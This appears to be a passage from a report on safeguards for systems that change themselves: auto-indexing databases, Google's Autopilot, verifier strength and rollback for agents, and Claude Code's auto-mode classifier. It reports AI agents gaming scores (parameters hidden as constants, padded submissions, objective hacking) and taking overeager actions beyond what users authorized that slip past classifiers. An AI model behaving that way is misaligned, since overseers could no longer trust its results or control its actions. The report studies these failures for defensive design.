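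The two aids worked best together, as long as they didn't both fail on the same conflict. When automatic resolution failed but the highlighting still worked, participants noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had automatic resolution alone, and missed it slightly less often. When both failed on the same conflict, the miss rate was 15 percentage points higher than with automatic resolution alone. An airline that lets its agent add the confirmation sentence unattended could add a similar second check by having a separate program use the booking records to count cancellations that lack a "yes". If that program relied on the agent's summaries of its conversations instead, one error could cause both to fail, and a maintainer who trusted the count would be less likely to check for herself.

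## Software that already tunes or updates itself

Database and computing-cluster software is a closer precedent for systems that change themselves than cars or insulin pumps are, because some of it alters its own configuration. Its makers have offered the same change both as a recommendation and as an automatic action.

### A database that adds its own indexes

A database index works like the index of a book. Without one, a database that needs every booking for a certain customer has to read the whole bookings table. With an index on customers, it goes straight to the right rows. But each index takes up space, and the database has to update it whenever the table changes, so too many indexes slow the database down. Chakkappen, Kunjibettu and colleagues observe in *Automatic Indexing in Oracle* (2025) that even skilled staff rarely revisit their choice of indexes when the data or the application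 changes, because the work takes so long.

Microsoft's Azure SQL Database, a cloud service, can do this work by itself. Microsoft's documentation of automatic tuning describes a loop with four steps.

1. Propose. The service monitors the queries that a database receives and looks for an index that might speed them up. It makes no proposal for tables larger than 10 GB, or if the index would push the database past 90% of its maximum size.
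2. Apply. The service builds the index at a time when the database is not busy.
3. Compare. It checks whether queries have become faster. This takes from 30 minutes to 72 hours, and longest for queries that seldom run.
4. Keep or revert. If performance gets worse at any point in the test, the service removes the index immediately. It also removes an index that brings no significant improvement.

Customers who don't want automatic changes can read the recommendations and decide for themselves. *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018), an article for database professionals, describes two ways to apply one. If a customer presses the "Apply" button, the service builds and tests the index exactly as it would have done unprompted, which is the "approval required" level on the ladder of designs. Typing the command herself gives her the most control over the change, but she loses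 the best check on it, because the service doesn't test the index and won't remove it if queries slow down.

That check catches many harmful indexes. *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) reports that Azure had to revert around 11% of automatically created indexes, citing a 2019 paper by the service's developers. If customers who created indexes themselves chose no better, about one in nine of their new indexes would slow something down and stay in place until somebody noticed.

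The 11% covers only indexes that made queries slower, so the other 89% may include some that didn't help. A 72-hour test can also miss an index's effect on a report that runs once a month.

### Why the predictions go wrong

Building an index to see whether it helps uses a lot of resources, so tuning software first has the database's query optimizer, the component that decides how to answer each query, estimate how much work the query would take if the index existed. The estimate depends on the number of rows predicted at each step, which is often too low. Wu, Dutt and colleagues trace most of the serious slowdowns to one result of this mistake. With the new index, going through one table and looking up matching rows in another, one at a time, appears to take little work, but a method that works well for ten rows is very slow for a million.

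A reviewer would have trouble spotting this, because the error is in an estimate that the recommendation relies on. Measuring the result after the change reveals it, even if no one understands the cause.

Wu, Dutt and colleagues also ran their own tests on four public benchmarks and ten real-world workloads. They tuned 724 queries individually and timed each one before and after. Total running time fell 47%, from 5.44 hours to 2.88, but 46 queries (6%) regressed.

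The 47% average saving depends heavily on one workload, which went from 2.43 hours to 0.29 and accounted for more than four-fifths of the time saved. Without it, the saving is about 14%. Three of the 14 workloads became slower overall, the worst by 17%. A company that switched on automatic indexing because of the average could easily have a database like one of those three, which is a good reason to measure each change where it will be used.

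When the researchers instead added one index at a time and compared each step with the previous one, roughly one step in ten made a query regress. In one real-world workload, total running time across the steps rose by 53%. Perhaps some indexes hurt performance until a complementary index is added. Software that makes changes one at a time runs in every intermediate configuration, so those need to perform well too.

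### Testing before users see the change

Azure tests a new index on live queries, so some users may get slow answers before the service removes it. Oracle's database tests a new index before letting users' queries use it.

Chakkappen and colleagues describe a background task that starts about every 15 minutes. It identifies which columns recent queries have searched and creates candidate indexes that exist only as descriptions and take up no space. It then checks whether the optimizer would use a candidate. If so, the task builds the index, hides it from users' queries, and re-runs past queries to see whether the index makes them faster.

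An index that speeds up a query by more than a set threshold becomes visible to everyone. If the query's speed changes little, the index stays invisible. If a query gets much slower, the database keeps that query on its old plan (the steps it used before) and can still use the index for other queries that benefit. This undo is more precise than Azure's, which removes the whole index.

Oracle runs these tests on the customer's working database rather than on a copy. A copy of a large database is hard to keep up to date, and companies typically replay only their main queries on it, so they can miss how much an index slows down writes. To protect users, the task can use only a limited share of the machine, and it ignores tables that change very heavily.

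Chakkappen and colleagues acknowledge that the database may never adopt an index that helps many queries a little, because the index can fall short of the threshold on each of them. They report a 15% performance improvement on a customer's workload. This is Oracle's own figure, but it is believable, partly because it is modest. In *AIM*, Yadav, Valluri and Zaït (2026) describe a similar system at Meta, tested on thousands of production databases. They claim that it guarantees production workloads won't regress.

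### How many customers use automatic indexing

*Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019) reports that the service generated recommendations for every database and applied them automatically for "a large fraction". That fraction is not a reliable measure of how many customers trusted the software to act, because it also reflects the default setting.

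Automatic tuning became generally available in 2016, and customers had to turn it on. *Automatic tuning will be a new default* (2017) announced that from January 2018 Microsoft would gradually turn the feature on for everyone who had not configured it. Subscription owners would get an email two weeks ahead and could opt out. By 2019 the "large fraction" probably included many customers who had never decided whether to use it.

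Microsoft later reversed part of this by turning off automatic index creation and removal by default, both for new servers and for existing ones that nobody had configured (*New Azure SQL Database automatic tuning default settings*, 2020). Its only explanation was that the new settings were "designed to provide optimal database performance", which isn't evidence that automatic indexing had failed.

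One kind of automatic tuning stayed on. When a query slows down because the database has switched to a new plan, the service restores the last plan that worked well. Microsoft may treat this differently from creating an index because the database has already used and measured the old plan, whereas a new index is untried. But the company isn't consistent, since automatic index creation is on by default in a newer product, SQL database in Microsoft Fabric.

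### Memory limits at Google

*Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes software that Google uses to manage the programs in its data centres. Each program, or job, runs as one or more tasks, and each task has a limit on how much memory it can use. The system may kill a task that runs out of memory because its limit is too low, while a limit that is too high reserves memory that goes unused. Engineers who set limits by hand tend to request far too much, because a crash is much worse for them than wasted memory.

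Autopilot sets the limit from the job's history. The simpler of its two methods takes a high percentile of past memory use, or the peak for jobs that can't tolerate crashes. Each measurement's weight halves every 48 hours. Autopilot then adds a safety margin of 10–15% and uses the highest recommendation from the past hour, so the limit rises quickly and falls slowly.

The other method uses machine learning. It runs many small models side by side, and each one picks the limit *L* that minimizes

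cost(*L*) = *a* × (samples above *L*) + *b* × (samples below *L*) + *c* × (1 if *L* is a change, 0 if not).

The first term represents the harm of running short, the second represents waste, and the third represents disruption, because a task with a new limit may have to move to another machine. Autopilot uses the model that would have had the lowest total on that job's recent history, with a penalty for switching between models. Engineers choose *a*, *b* and *c*, so people still decide how much waste to accept to avoid one crash.

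Rzadca and colleagues compared four groups of 5,000 jobs over a month. A task with a hard memory limit is killed as soon as it exceeds the limit, while one with a soft limit is killed only if the machine runs short of memory. A job-day is one job running for one day.

| How the limit was set | Reserved memory left unused, on average | Job-days with no out-of-memory failure | Job-days with serious failures |
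|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 98.7% | 807 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 97.5% | 994 |
| Autopilot, simpler method | 31% | over 99.5% | 131 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | over 99.5% | 98 |

A serious failure here means a job lost at least five tasks, or a seventh of its tasks if that is more. Autopilot's jobs wasted less memory and failed less often, even though tighter limits would normally cause more failures. This is probably because limits set by hand are too generous on most days and out of date on the few days when they matter. On 10,000 manually managed jobs, engineers changed the limits only 334 times in the month.

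The machine-learning method kills individual tasks more often than the simpler one (0.013 versus 0.002 times per task per day). Google accepts this because most jobs run many copies of each task, and the others take over when one is killed.

### Who chose Autopilot

These jobs were not randomly assigned, because owners of large jobs decided whether to use Autopilot. Some jobs may have stayed on manual limits because Autopilot handled them badly. The comparison would then overstate Autopilot's benefits, since Autopilot would be left with the easier jobs. Google ran randomized tests on small groups of jobs, but it could not move large, important ones without their owners' consent.

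Rzadca and colleagues followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. In the month before the switch, an average of 75% of the jobs' reserved memory went unused, compared with 20% in the month after. The number of job-days with an out-of-memory failure fell from 348 to 48. Because each job is compared with itself, differences between easy and difficult jobs can't explain these drops.

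The sample includes only jobs that switched successfully, though Rzadca and colleagues write that most do. These jobs were also more wasteful than the typical manual job, so they had more to gain. Almost all of them went from hard limits to soft ones when they switched, which could by itself have prevented some failures. These limitations seem unlikely to account for a fall in waste from 75% to 20%, but the improvement in reliability is less certain.

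Google spread Autopilot through persuasion and defaults. Its standard dashboard showed owners the limits Autopilot would have set, even for jobs that didn't use it, so they could watch it for weeks before trusting it. After simulations and small trials went well, Google switched it on for all new jobs and all existing small ones (up to roughly ten machines' worth of resources), with plenty of notice and the option to opt out. Rzadca and colleagues report "practically no user backlash". Autopilot eventually managed more than 48% of the resources in use across Google's fleet, though, as at Microsoft, that figure includes both people who chose it and people who kept the default.

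Owners of some large services had their own rules for sizing jobs, often refined over years. Google let them plug those rules into Autopilot, which then applied the results. Within three months, these custom rules governed 13% of the fleet's resources. The owners were evidently willing to let software resize their jobs as long as they could choose the rules it followed.

### What approval would have cost

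Autopilot changes limits a few hundred times as often as people do. For 10,000 jobs, it makes roughly 100,000 changes a month. If engineers had to spend a minute approving each one, the work would take about ten people full time, and the earlier evidence on approval fatigue suggests that they would soon stop reading the changes. Rzadca and colleagues estimate that a manual change actually takes about 30 minutes, including the edit, a colleague's review and the rollout.

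An advisory-only version could send each owner a monthly batch of recommendations, but it would lose most of the benefit on days when memory use changes suddenly. Rzadca and colleagues describe a manually managed job whose new version had a memory leak. As tasks ran out of memory, its monitoring began paging the on-call engineer at about 17:30, but the memory limit wasn't raised until 19:30. Autopilot would probably have raised it at once, giving the engineer time to find the leak and restore the previous version.

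Automatic changes can also make faults harder to diagnose. After one group's job moved to Autopilot, it began to run out of memory, and the group blamed the new limits. Weeks later, they found a rare bug in their own program that the generous manual limit had hidden. When software and people both change a system, a failure soon after an automatic change is weak evidence that the change caused it.

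### Why these changes could go unattended

All of these systems have a target that a computer can measure, such as the running time of a query or the amount of unused memory, but developers still had to decide what to count. Oracle includes the work of updating an index when data changes. A database that timed only searches would keep adding indexes until writes became very slow.

The effect of a change also shows up quickly. A busy database runs the same queries thousands of times a day, so a test of a few hours or days is often enough. Autopilot can compare memory limits without trying them, because it can calculate from a job's recorded memory use how every other limit would have performed. This doesn't work when a task runs out of memory and is killed, because the record doesn't show how much more it would have used. When an AI agent gets a new sentence in its instructions, the results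 don't show how a different sentence would have performed, because customers might have answered differently.

These changes are also simple to undo. Azure can remove an index without changing the data, Oracle can return a query to its stored plan, and Autopilot can raise a limit again within minutes. Azure keeps a history of its changes for 21 days, so staff can trace a recent slowdown to a particular index.

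The designers also confined the software to changes that can do only limited kinds of damage. An ordinary index affects how fast a query runs but not which rows it finds. A unique index also makes the database reject duplicate entries, which can cause an application to fail. Oracle's automatic indexes are never unique, and Azure never removes a unique index automatically. The software may therefore slow a database down, but it shouldn't make it return wrong results. The confirmation sentence in the airline's instructions isn't limited in this way, because its purpose is to change what the agent does.

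Autopilot adjusts limits all day without human approval, but it doesn't change the method it uses to choose them. When Google's engineers have a new method, they first simulate it on past data, then run it alongside the live system, logging its recommendations without applying them. They look closely at the jobs on which it did worst, which has exposed both bugs and unintended effects. Next they let it control a small fraction of users' jobs in one cluster, where other clusters can take over the traffic if it fails completely. They then extend it to the rest of the fleet one cluster at a time, with hours in between, and can roll it back if something looks wrong. Autopilot's record is therefore good evidence for letting software adjust a number within a fixed method, but much weaker evidence for letting it replace the method.

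## Checks and undo needed before a system changes itself unattended

Azure can build indexes unattended because it can time the queries and drop the roughly one in nine indexes that slow them down. An airline can restore an agent's old instructions just as easily, but timing its responses won't show whether a new sentence in the instructions made the agent better. A person or an AI model has to read the conversations and judge. If a model does this, the airline needs to know how often that model is wrong before letting changes go live based on its judgments.

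Under Wang and Qi's rule, a self-change may go live without a person's approval only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured its verifier's reliability and found it good enough. Otherwise the platform refuses the change and leaves the decision to a person. Refusing a change is different from rejecting it for doing worse in testing, and a refused change may be excellent.

A system that changes itself unattended needs both a reliable verifier and an easy undo, because neither can make up for the lack of the other. Even a very good verifier makes mistakes, and those mistakes are permanent if the old version can't be restored. If the undo is easy but the verifier is useless, the platform will keep installing and removing changes more or less at random, and customers will be exposed to the results.

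The rule covers only honest mistakes, since Wang and Qi exclude attackers and misaligned agents (agents that pursue goals their developers didn't intend). An agent that wanted to get a bad change approved could look for cases its verifier gets wrong, and measuring the verifier on ordinary cases wouldn't show how often the agent would succeed.

### Measuring how far to trust a verifier

In Wang and Qi's experiments, a verifier reads the record of a conversation between an airline agent and a simulated customer, then passes or fails the conversation. The platform admits a change if the verifier rates the agent's conversations higher with the change than without it. Verifier strength is the verifier's agreement with a trusted reference on the same conversations. The reference is a program that checks whether the booking database ended up in the correct state and, in a few cases, whether the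 agent gave the customer the required information.

The measure of agreement is the Matthews correlation. Let *a* be the number of good conversations that the verifier passes, *b* the bad ones it fails, *c* the bad ones it passes and *d* the good ones it fails. Then

strength = (*ab* − *cd*) / √[(*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)].

A verifier that always agrees with the reference scores 1, and one that always disagrees scores −1. Wang and Qi's AI judge assessed 80 conversations, of which the reference passed 38. The judge's error rates imply that *a* = 30, *b* = 38, *c* = 4 and *d* = 8, so its strength is (1,140 − 32) / 1,580, or 0.70.

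A judge that approves everything never fails a conversation, so *b* and *d* are both zero, which makes the top and bottom of the fraction zero. By convention, the score is then 0. This score is used instead of plain accuracy because the same judge would be right 90% of the time in a queue where 90% of the work is good, although its verdicts contain no information.

| Verifier | Strength | Bad conversations passed | Good conversations failed |
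|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 0.70 | 10% | 21% |
| Program that compares the agent's actions with a model solution | 0.67 | 21% | 12% |
| Approve everything | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The first two verifiers have almost the same strength, but one tends to pass bad work and the other to reject good work. Passing bad work is usually the worse error for an unattended change, so Wang and Qi recommend a separate limit on the false-admit rate. With so few tasks, the difference between the two verifiers could be due to chance.

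The 80 conversations came from only 20 tasks, each run four times. All four of the judge's false admits came from one task, and all eight of its false rejects came from two. Allowing for this clustering, its strength could be from 0.36 to 1.00, and its false-admit rate could be as high as about 37%. To show that a verifier passes no more than 5% of bad work, an airline would need about 59 different tasks that the agent had failed, with no false admits among them, but the whole airline benchmark has only 50 tasks.

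These are also error rates for conversations, which aren't the same as error rates for changes. If the judge wrongly passes the same conversation with and without the confirmation sentence, the error cancels out of the comparison. But if the sentence makes the agent produce more conversations that the judge wrongly passes, a bad change could look like a large improvement.

The reference used to score a judge matters as much as how closely the judge agrees with it. When a customer does want her booking cancelled, the database ends up the same whether or not the agent asked first. A database check would therefore miss some of the behaviour that the confirmation sentence is meant to correct, and a judge that flagged the missing question could be marked wrong. Many businesses also have no program to run such a check. Wang and Qi suggest labelling a balanced set of conversations once and rescoring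 the verifier against that set whenever the verifier's model or settings change.

### A judge that kept giving the same score

The need to re-measure comes from a failure on Wang and Qi's own platform. Before the platform trains a model on past work, an AI judge scores the diversity of the training examples from 0 to 1, and the platform rejects sets that score too low. The judge is instructed to score a set higher if it covers a wide range of starting tasks and lower if a few tasks dominate.

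In the live setup, the judge did not follow the second instruction. It returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or five-sixths. It also returned 0.250 when the researchers removed every mention of imbalance from its input. It never reported an error, and the team had assumed it worked because it always produced a score.

In nine of 37 configurations, the score stayed the same at every level of imbalance. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, the one in production. But 33 of the 37 configurations used that model, so the count alone doesn't show that it was the cause. In a matched comparison on identical inputs, however, only the two larger models responded to imbalance.

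Wang and Qi conclude that a gate can look healthy "while approving anything", which goes a little further than their result. With a score stuck at 0.250, the gate could also reject everything, depending on the pass mark, and the same judge did respond to imbalance in some other configurations. But anyone reading the judge's log would have seen a steady run of confident scores.

They recommend two small tests. The first is to delete the property the verifier is supposed to judge and see whether the verifier's scores change, which took 40 model calls. The second is to confirm that the settings the verifier relies on take effect. Three of their settings did not, one of them because the company's gateway dropped the required output format from each request without warning.

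In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) found a similar fault in a support assistant at Argonne National Laboratory. They had requested the model's least random output, but their gateway did not apply the setting. Two identical runs produced different searches for all 78 questions, which changed 16% of the system's diagnoses. They now store the searches and reuse them.

Wang and Qi fixed their judge by adding a rule that capped the score at 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples. The judge then followed the rule in all 16 settings where it applied. But the judge's input already included the imbalance as a number, so a line of ordinary code could have applied the same rule.

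### Do weaker verifiers admit worse changes?

The rule assumes that they do, and Wang and Qi's attempt to demonstrate this produced no clear result. They took eight versions of the airline agent's instructions, some of which they had weakened by deleting a section. To create verifiers of known strength, they flipped a share of the reference's verdicts at random. They then measured how much worse the chosen version did on new tasks than the version a perfect verifier would have chosen.

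The loss was 0.3 percentage points at a strength of 0.6, 1.6 points at 0.4 and 6.7 points at about zero. The loss grew as strength fell, as predicted, but the margin of error easily includes no effect. The test had only 20 tasks, and Wang and Qi estimate that it needed about 220. They found no trend in a second test with a retail agent, where the candidates were even more alike. Even in the airline test, the perfect verifier's choice was only 6.9 points better than the average candidate, so picking at random could not lose much.

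The test may also make mediocre verifiers look better than they are. Random mistakes tend to cancel out when a verifier judges many conversations, but the real AI judge made the same mistake each time it saw the same task. A real judge with a strength of 0.7 could therefore choose worse than an artificial one of the same strength.

Nobody yet knows how strong a verifier needs to be. The strength at which losses began was 0.41, 0.49 or 0.56, depending on how many conversations went into each decision, and Wang and Qi advise each platform to find its own threshold. Their AI judge's strength of 0.70 is above all three values, but the bottom of its range, 0.36, is below them. An airline with only that evidence would have good reason to keep a person in the loop. Measuring strength would be worthwhile even without this experiment, because a verifier with zero strength gives no grounds for admitting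 any change.

### What an undo brings back

The other half of the rule is about recoverability, which covers whether undoing a change needs approval, how much of the old behaviour the undo restores, and how much the change affected while it was live.

A platform that has kept the old instructions can undo a change by restoring them, which requires no judgment. If it has retrained a model without keeping a copy of the old one, it has to reverse the change with a new one, and the verifier that failed to catch the original mistake has to judge the repair.

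Wang and Qi compared the two kinds of undo on an edit to the agent's instructions. They measured restoration as the share of tasks that come out the same after the undo as before the change. The agent and the simulated customer both vary from run to run, so even two runs of the unchanged agent agreed on only 95% of 20 tasks. After the platform restored a stored copy, agreement with the original was also 95%, with a margin of about four points either way on the difference. This was expected because the restored text is identical, but it confirms that the test can detect a complete restoration.

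They then hid the old instructions and had a model write an undo. Its three attempts agreed with the original agent on 75%, 83% and 90% of 30 tasks, while the unchanged agent agreed with itself on 98%. The attempts fell short of that baseline by 16 points on average. Because the three were close rewrites of one another, they test only one kind of regenerated undo, and they were tested on different tasks from the stored copy. The verifier also rejected all three. In live use, a rejection could leave the airline stuck with the change it was trying to remove.

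Even a perfect undo can't reverse what an agent has already done. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, restoring its earlier instructions doesn't bring the money back. Wang and Qi measured how many outcomes a change affects, which they call its blast radius, by putting three admitted changes into service one at a time and running the agent on 50 tasks. Between 24% and 28% of outcomes differed from the original agent's, compared with 8% when they re-ran the original. The changes therefore altered about 17% of outcomes beyond the usual variation.

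Of the outcomes that flipped, 20 went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass. The airline's overall success rate would hardly have moved, so a manager watching it would have thought the edit did nothing, even though customers would have met 20 failures on tasks the agent used to handle. The airline could limit the damage by using a new sentence in a small share of conversations first, much as Google extends a new Autopilot method one cluster at a time.

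Wang and Qi tested only edits to instructions, in simulation, with one company's platform behind the rule. They apply the rule to tool definitions, skills and weights by reasoning from the definitions.

### A gate the system cannot edit

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a smaller circuit for a given job. The agent can propose changes to its own prompts, tools, skills and accumulated advice. It can't make edits that would let it change its own grade, so it has no write access to the files that contain the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the budget and the rules for accepting changes.

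Each proposed self-change has to pass these checks.

1. It edits only permitted files, and no more than 12 of them.
2. The agent's score falls by no more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, on either the familiar tasks or a held-out set. The allowance is for ordinary variation between runs.
3. The agent costs no more than 1.5 times as much to run as the current version.
4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the system holds the change for a person.

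The last check stops the changes that look best because a sudden jump in score may well mean that the agent has found a flaw in the scoring. A person can then look for the flaw.

Because the allowances apply to each change separately, they can add up. If each version is compared only with the one before it, ten changes that each lower the score by 0.02 would all pass and together lower it by 0.2. Three changes that each raise costs by half would more than triple them. Occasionally comparing the current version with a fixed early one would catch this drift.

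The gate has judged only one change that the system derived from its own experience, a set of four lessons such as not repeating searches recorded in earlier notes. The agent's score on familiar tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, but its running cost doubled, so the gate rejected the change. Both versions scored a perfect 1.000 on the held-out tasks, so those tasks could have revealed harm but not improvement. Ganesan writes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems. There is also no evidence about how many harmful changes the gate would catch. Wang and Qi's rule would not allow an unmeasured verifier like this one to approve changes unattended.

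### Automated diagnosis with human approval

People control every change to AskALCF, the Argonne system, that reaches users. The system answers questions about the laboratory's supercomputers, reads its own logs to find out why an answer failed, and can draft new documentation to fill a gap. The account it uses to propose documentation changes cannot merge them, so a designated owner has to approve each one. None of its drafts has yet gone through that process to the live system.

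Jiang and colleagues' work is most useful for showing how to tell a real improvement from noise. They ran 16 trials of the component that diagnoses failures. Four were controls, and the other 12 tested changes that people had proposed to the rules or prompts. They accepted three of the 12. The component's agreement with human experts rose from 108 to 123 of 150 cases, and from 35 to 40 of the 52 cases held out for evaluation.

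In one kind of control, Jiang and colleagues edited a prompt without changing its meaning. The edit changed 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another, and only two diagnoses changed in both. Two of the three changes they accepted improved agreement by only three cases each, and noise of that size could produce such a gain. They accepted these two because they had predicted which cases would improve and which would stay the same, and both predictions held.

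They also tested an instruction meant to stop the assistant from asking unnecessary questions. In the first run, one model asked a clarifying question in 145 of 288 cases. When they re-ran it unchanged, the number fell to 128, and with the instruction it was 101. The drop of 27 from the re-run is a fairer estimate of the instruction's effect than the drop of 44 from the first run.

The instruction also increased the number of cases in which the assistant should have asked and didn't, from 4 to 9 with that model and from 17 to 24 with another. The airline's confirmation sentence involves the same tradeoff in reverse. A verifier can count both kinds of error, but someone has to decide how many needless questions are as bad as one mistaken cancellation. That person could decide once, in advance, and write the decision into the verifier.

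### The automated approver in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode is an automated approver in everyday use. It blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than the 1,053 paid testers did. It judges an agent's actions rather than the agent's changes to itself, but the problem is similar. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the design and the error rates as of March 2026.

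Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go through without a check. So do edits to files in the project folder, because the user can review and reverse them. Other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to an AI classifier that works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter instructed to block when in doubt. In the second, the model reconsiders only the blocked actions, reasoning step by step.

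| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Without it, the filter would block about one in twelve of the harmless actions that reach it, and users would probably turn the check off. The low false-alarm rate also suggests that auto mode didn't beat the testers just by blocking everything.

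The 0.4% comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. The 17% comes from 52 overeager actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorized, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Staff had refused those actions or flagged them later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. Independent researchers who stress-tested auto mode with deliberately vague requests found that it missed a larger share.

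Dangerous actions are rare, so most blocked actions are likely to be harmless. If 10 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, auto mode would stop about eight of them and some 40 harmless ones. Blocking a harmless action causes little disruption, because the agent gets the reason for the block and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

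In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A verifier could make the same mistake with a self-change. If the maintainer once wrote "make the agent more careful with cancellations", the verifier might treat that as consent to a sentence that makes the agent refuse cancellations.

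The classifier receives what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed those so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, and found that including them, along with the results of the agent's earlier actions, made the classifier worse at catching overreach. The airline could similarly show its verifier the proposed sentence and the conversations, but not the system's argument for the sentence.

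By default, the classifier also blocks an agent from changing its own permission settings. The exemption for project files is a weak point, however, because instructions for coding agents often sit in an ordinary project file, and an edit to that file could skip the classifier unless another rule caught it. Anthropic writes that auto mode should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

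### Why judging one's own changes is harder

The Gödel Machine, a theoretical design proposed in 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the new version was better. Ren and colleagues describe a method from the 1990s that undid self-modifications when they failed to increase the system's long-term rewards. EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, relied heavily on its user to throw out the bad ones.

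Nobody can prove that a sentence in an agent's instructions will help, so current systems test their changes. However, a system can do well on a test for the wrong reasons. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that score well. Its developers reported objective hacking, in which it raised its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

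Ganesan reports four such incidents, most of which took a single round of work. In one, the task was to add ten-digit numbers using a neural network with as few adjustable parameters as possible. In two and a half minutes, an agent reduced the count to one by rewriting four parameters as constants in the code, where the scoring program didn't count them. In another, agents searching telescope data for planets submitted hundreds of doubtful signals because the scoring gave credit for each one.

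These agents gamed the scores of their research problems, not the check on changes to themselves, but they show how quickly a capable agent can find a gap in a scoring rule. In two of the four incidents, an agent had described the loophole in its notes or final message before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. Reading those notes is an easy precaution, though it won't help against an agent that conceals what it is doing. Hidden test data, together with known good and bad examples for checking the scoring program, was the better defence.

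A system can also misjudge itself without any gaming. In three runs, Ganesan let agents choose the problem and write the scoring program. One chose sorting networks, circuits that put numbers in order using as few comparisons as possible, but its program gave worse networks higher scores. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The system checked the program on known examples, a second agent tried to fool it with 23 fake solutions, and a third checked the final answer independently. These checks tested only whether the program accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, not whether better networks scored higher.

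No agent found a network of 179, so the mistake did no harm. If one had, the system would have treated the discovery as a step backwards and left it out of the report. Ganesan had made the same error by hand on another task and caught it before any agent started work, so people make this mistake too. But several AI checks in a row gave less protection than their number suggests, because they all omitted the same question.

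Models also tend to favour their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and models preferred their own output to better human work. If the model that drafts the airline's sentence also decides whether to keep it, it could be biased against the old instructions, which a person may have written. Using a different model as the judge should reduce this bias but won't remove mistakes that both models make.

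Models also have trouble judging proposals whose value nobody can measure directly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, while guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance, so better general ability has evidently not brought better judgement on this test.

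The 77% estimate for humans comes from pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because researchers were confident about them and gave the two proposals clearly different scores. Agreement on a random pair would be lower. The benchmark measures whether models' choices match researchers' preferences, and the researchers could be wrong about which project would turn out better.

Some models approve nearly everything. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, reports that an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognized every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognized 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones. Rewording a verifier's instructions can therefore change which errors it makes, and a strength measured with the old wording no longer applies.

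Models do better when the result of a decision can be measured. *TasteVal* (2026) tested them on designing experiments with measurable outcomes, and the best model beat the human experts. Some effects of the airline's sentence are easier to measure than others. A program can check whether the agent got a "yes" before each cancellation, and an AI judge can learn from labelled examples what counts as a "yes". It is harder to score from a transcript whether customers now find the agent tiresome, and a verifier that checks only for confirmations will never reject a sentence for annoying customers.

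## Who answers for a change

Some bad changes will get past any verifier or reviewer. Suppose the confirmation sentence makes the airline's agent ask for a needless second "yes", and a customer closes the chat too soon and loses her fare. Asking who is accountable can mean asking whom people will blame, who legally has to pay, or whether the airline can reconstruct what happened. Colleagues may blame the maintainer while the airline pays the customer, and both can happen before anyone has established that the sentence caused the problem.

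### When the person and the machine both get it wrong

A maintainer who approves a bad sentence has made a mistake, and so has the system that drafted it. Awad and Levine (2020) studied such shared mistakes using hypothetical car crashes. Each car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to watch and step in if needed, and either could be a person or a machine. In some crashes, the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the second driver did nothing, so both erred. In others, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver swerved into the pedestrian.

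Participants rated, on 100-point scales, how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. When only one driver made a mistake, that driver's ratings were about 64 points higher than the other's in the first study, with no reliable difference between humans and machines. When both erred, the human's ratings were about 17 points higher than the machine's. Having a person in the car seems to have lowered the machine's ratings. A machine that drove at the pedestrian was rated 57 when its backup was a human and 68 when its backup was another machine, even though its action was the same.

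The size of this effect is much less certain than its direction. Across five studies, the gap between human and machine ranged from 2.6 to 17.5 points. The smallest gap, which would hardly matter to a maintainer, came from the best sample, 2,000 people representative of the US population. The previous study used the same kind of realistic newspaper report with online volunteers and found a gap of 10.7 points, so the difference in participants probably explains much of the drop.

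In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues found a similar shift in office work. Their 1,801 participants read about a two-member bank lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, with no sign of which member was at fault. Participants held a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as the employee. They also saw the AI as less autonomous, which the researchers think explains the shift. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

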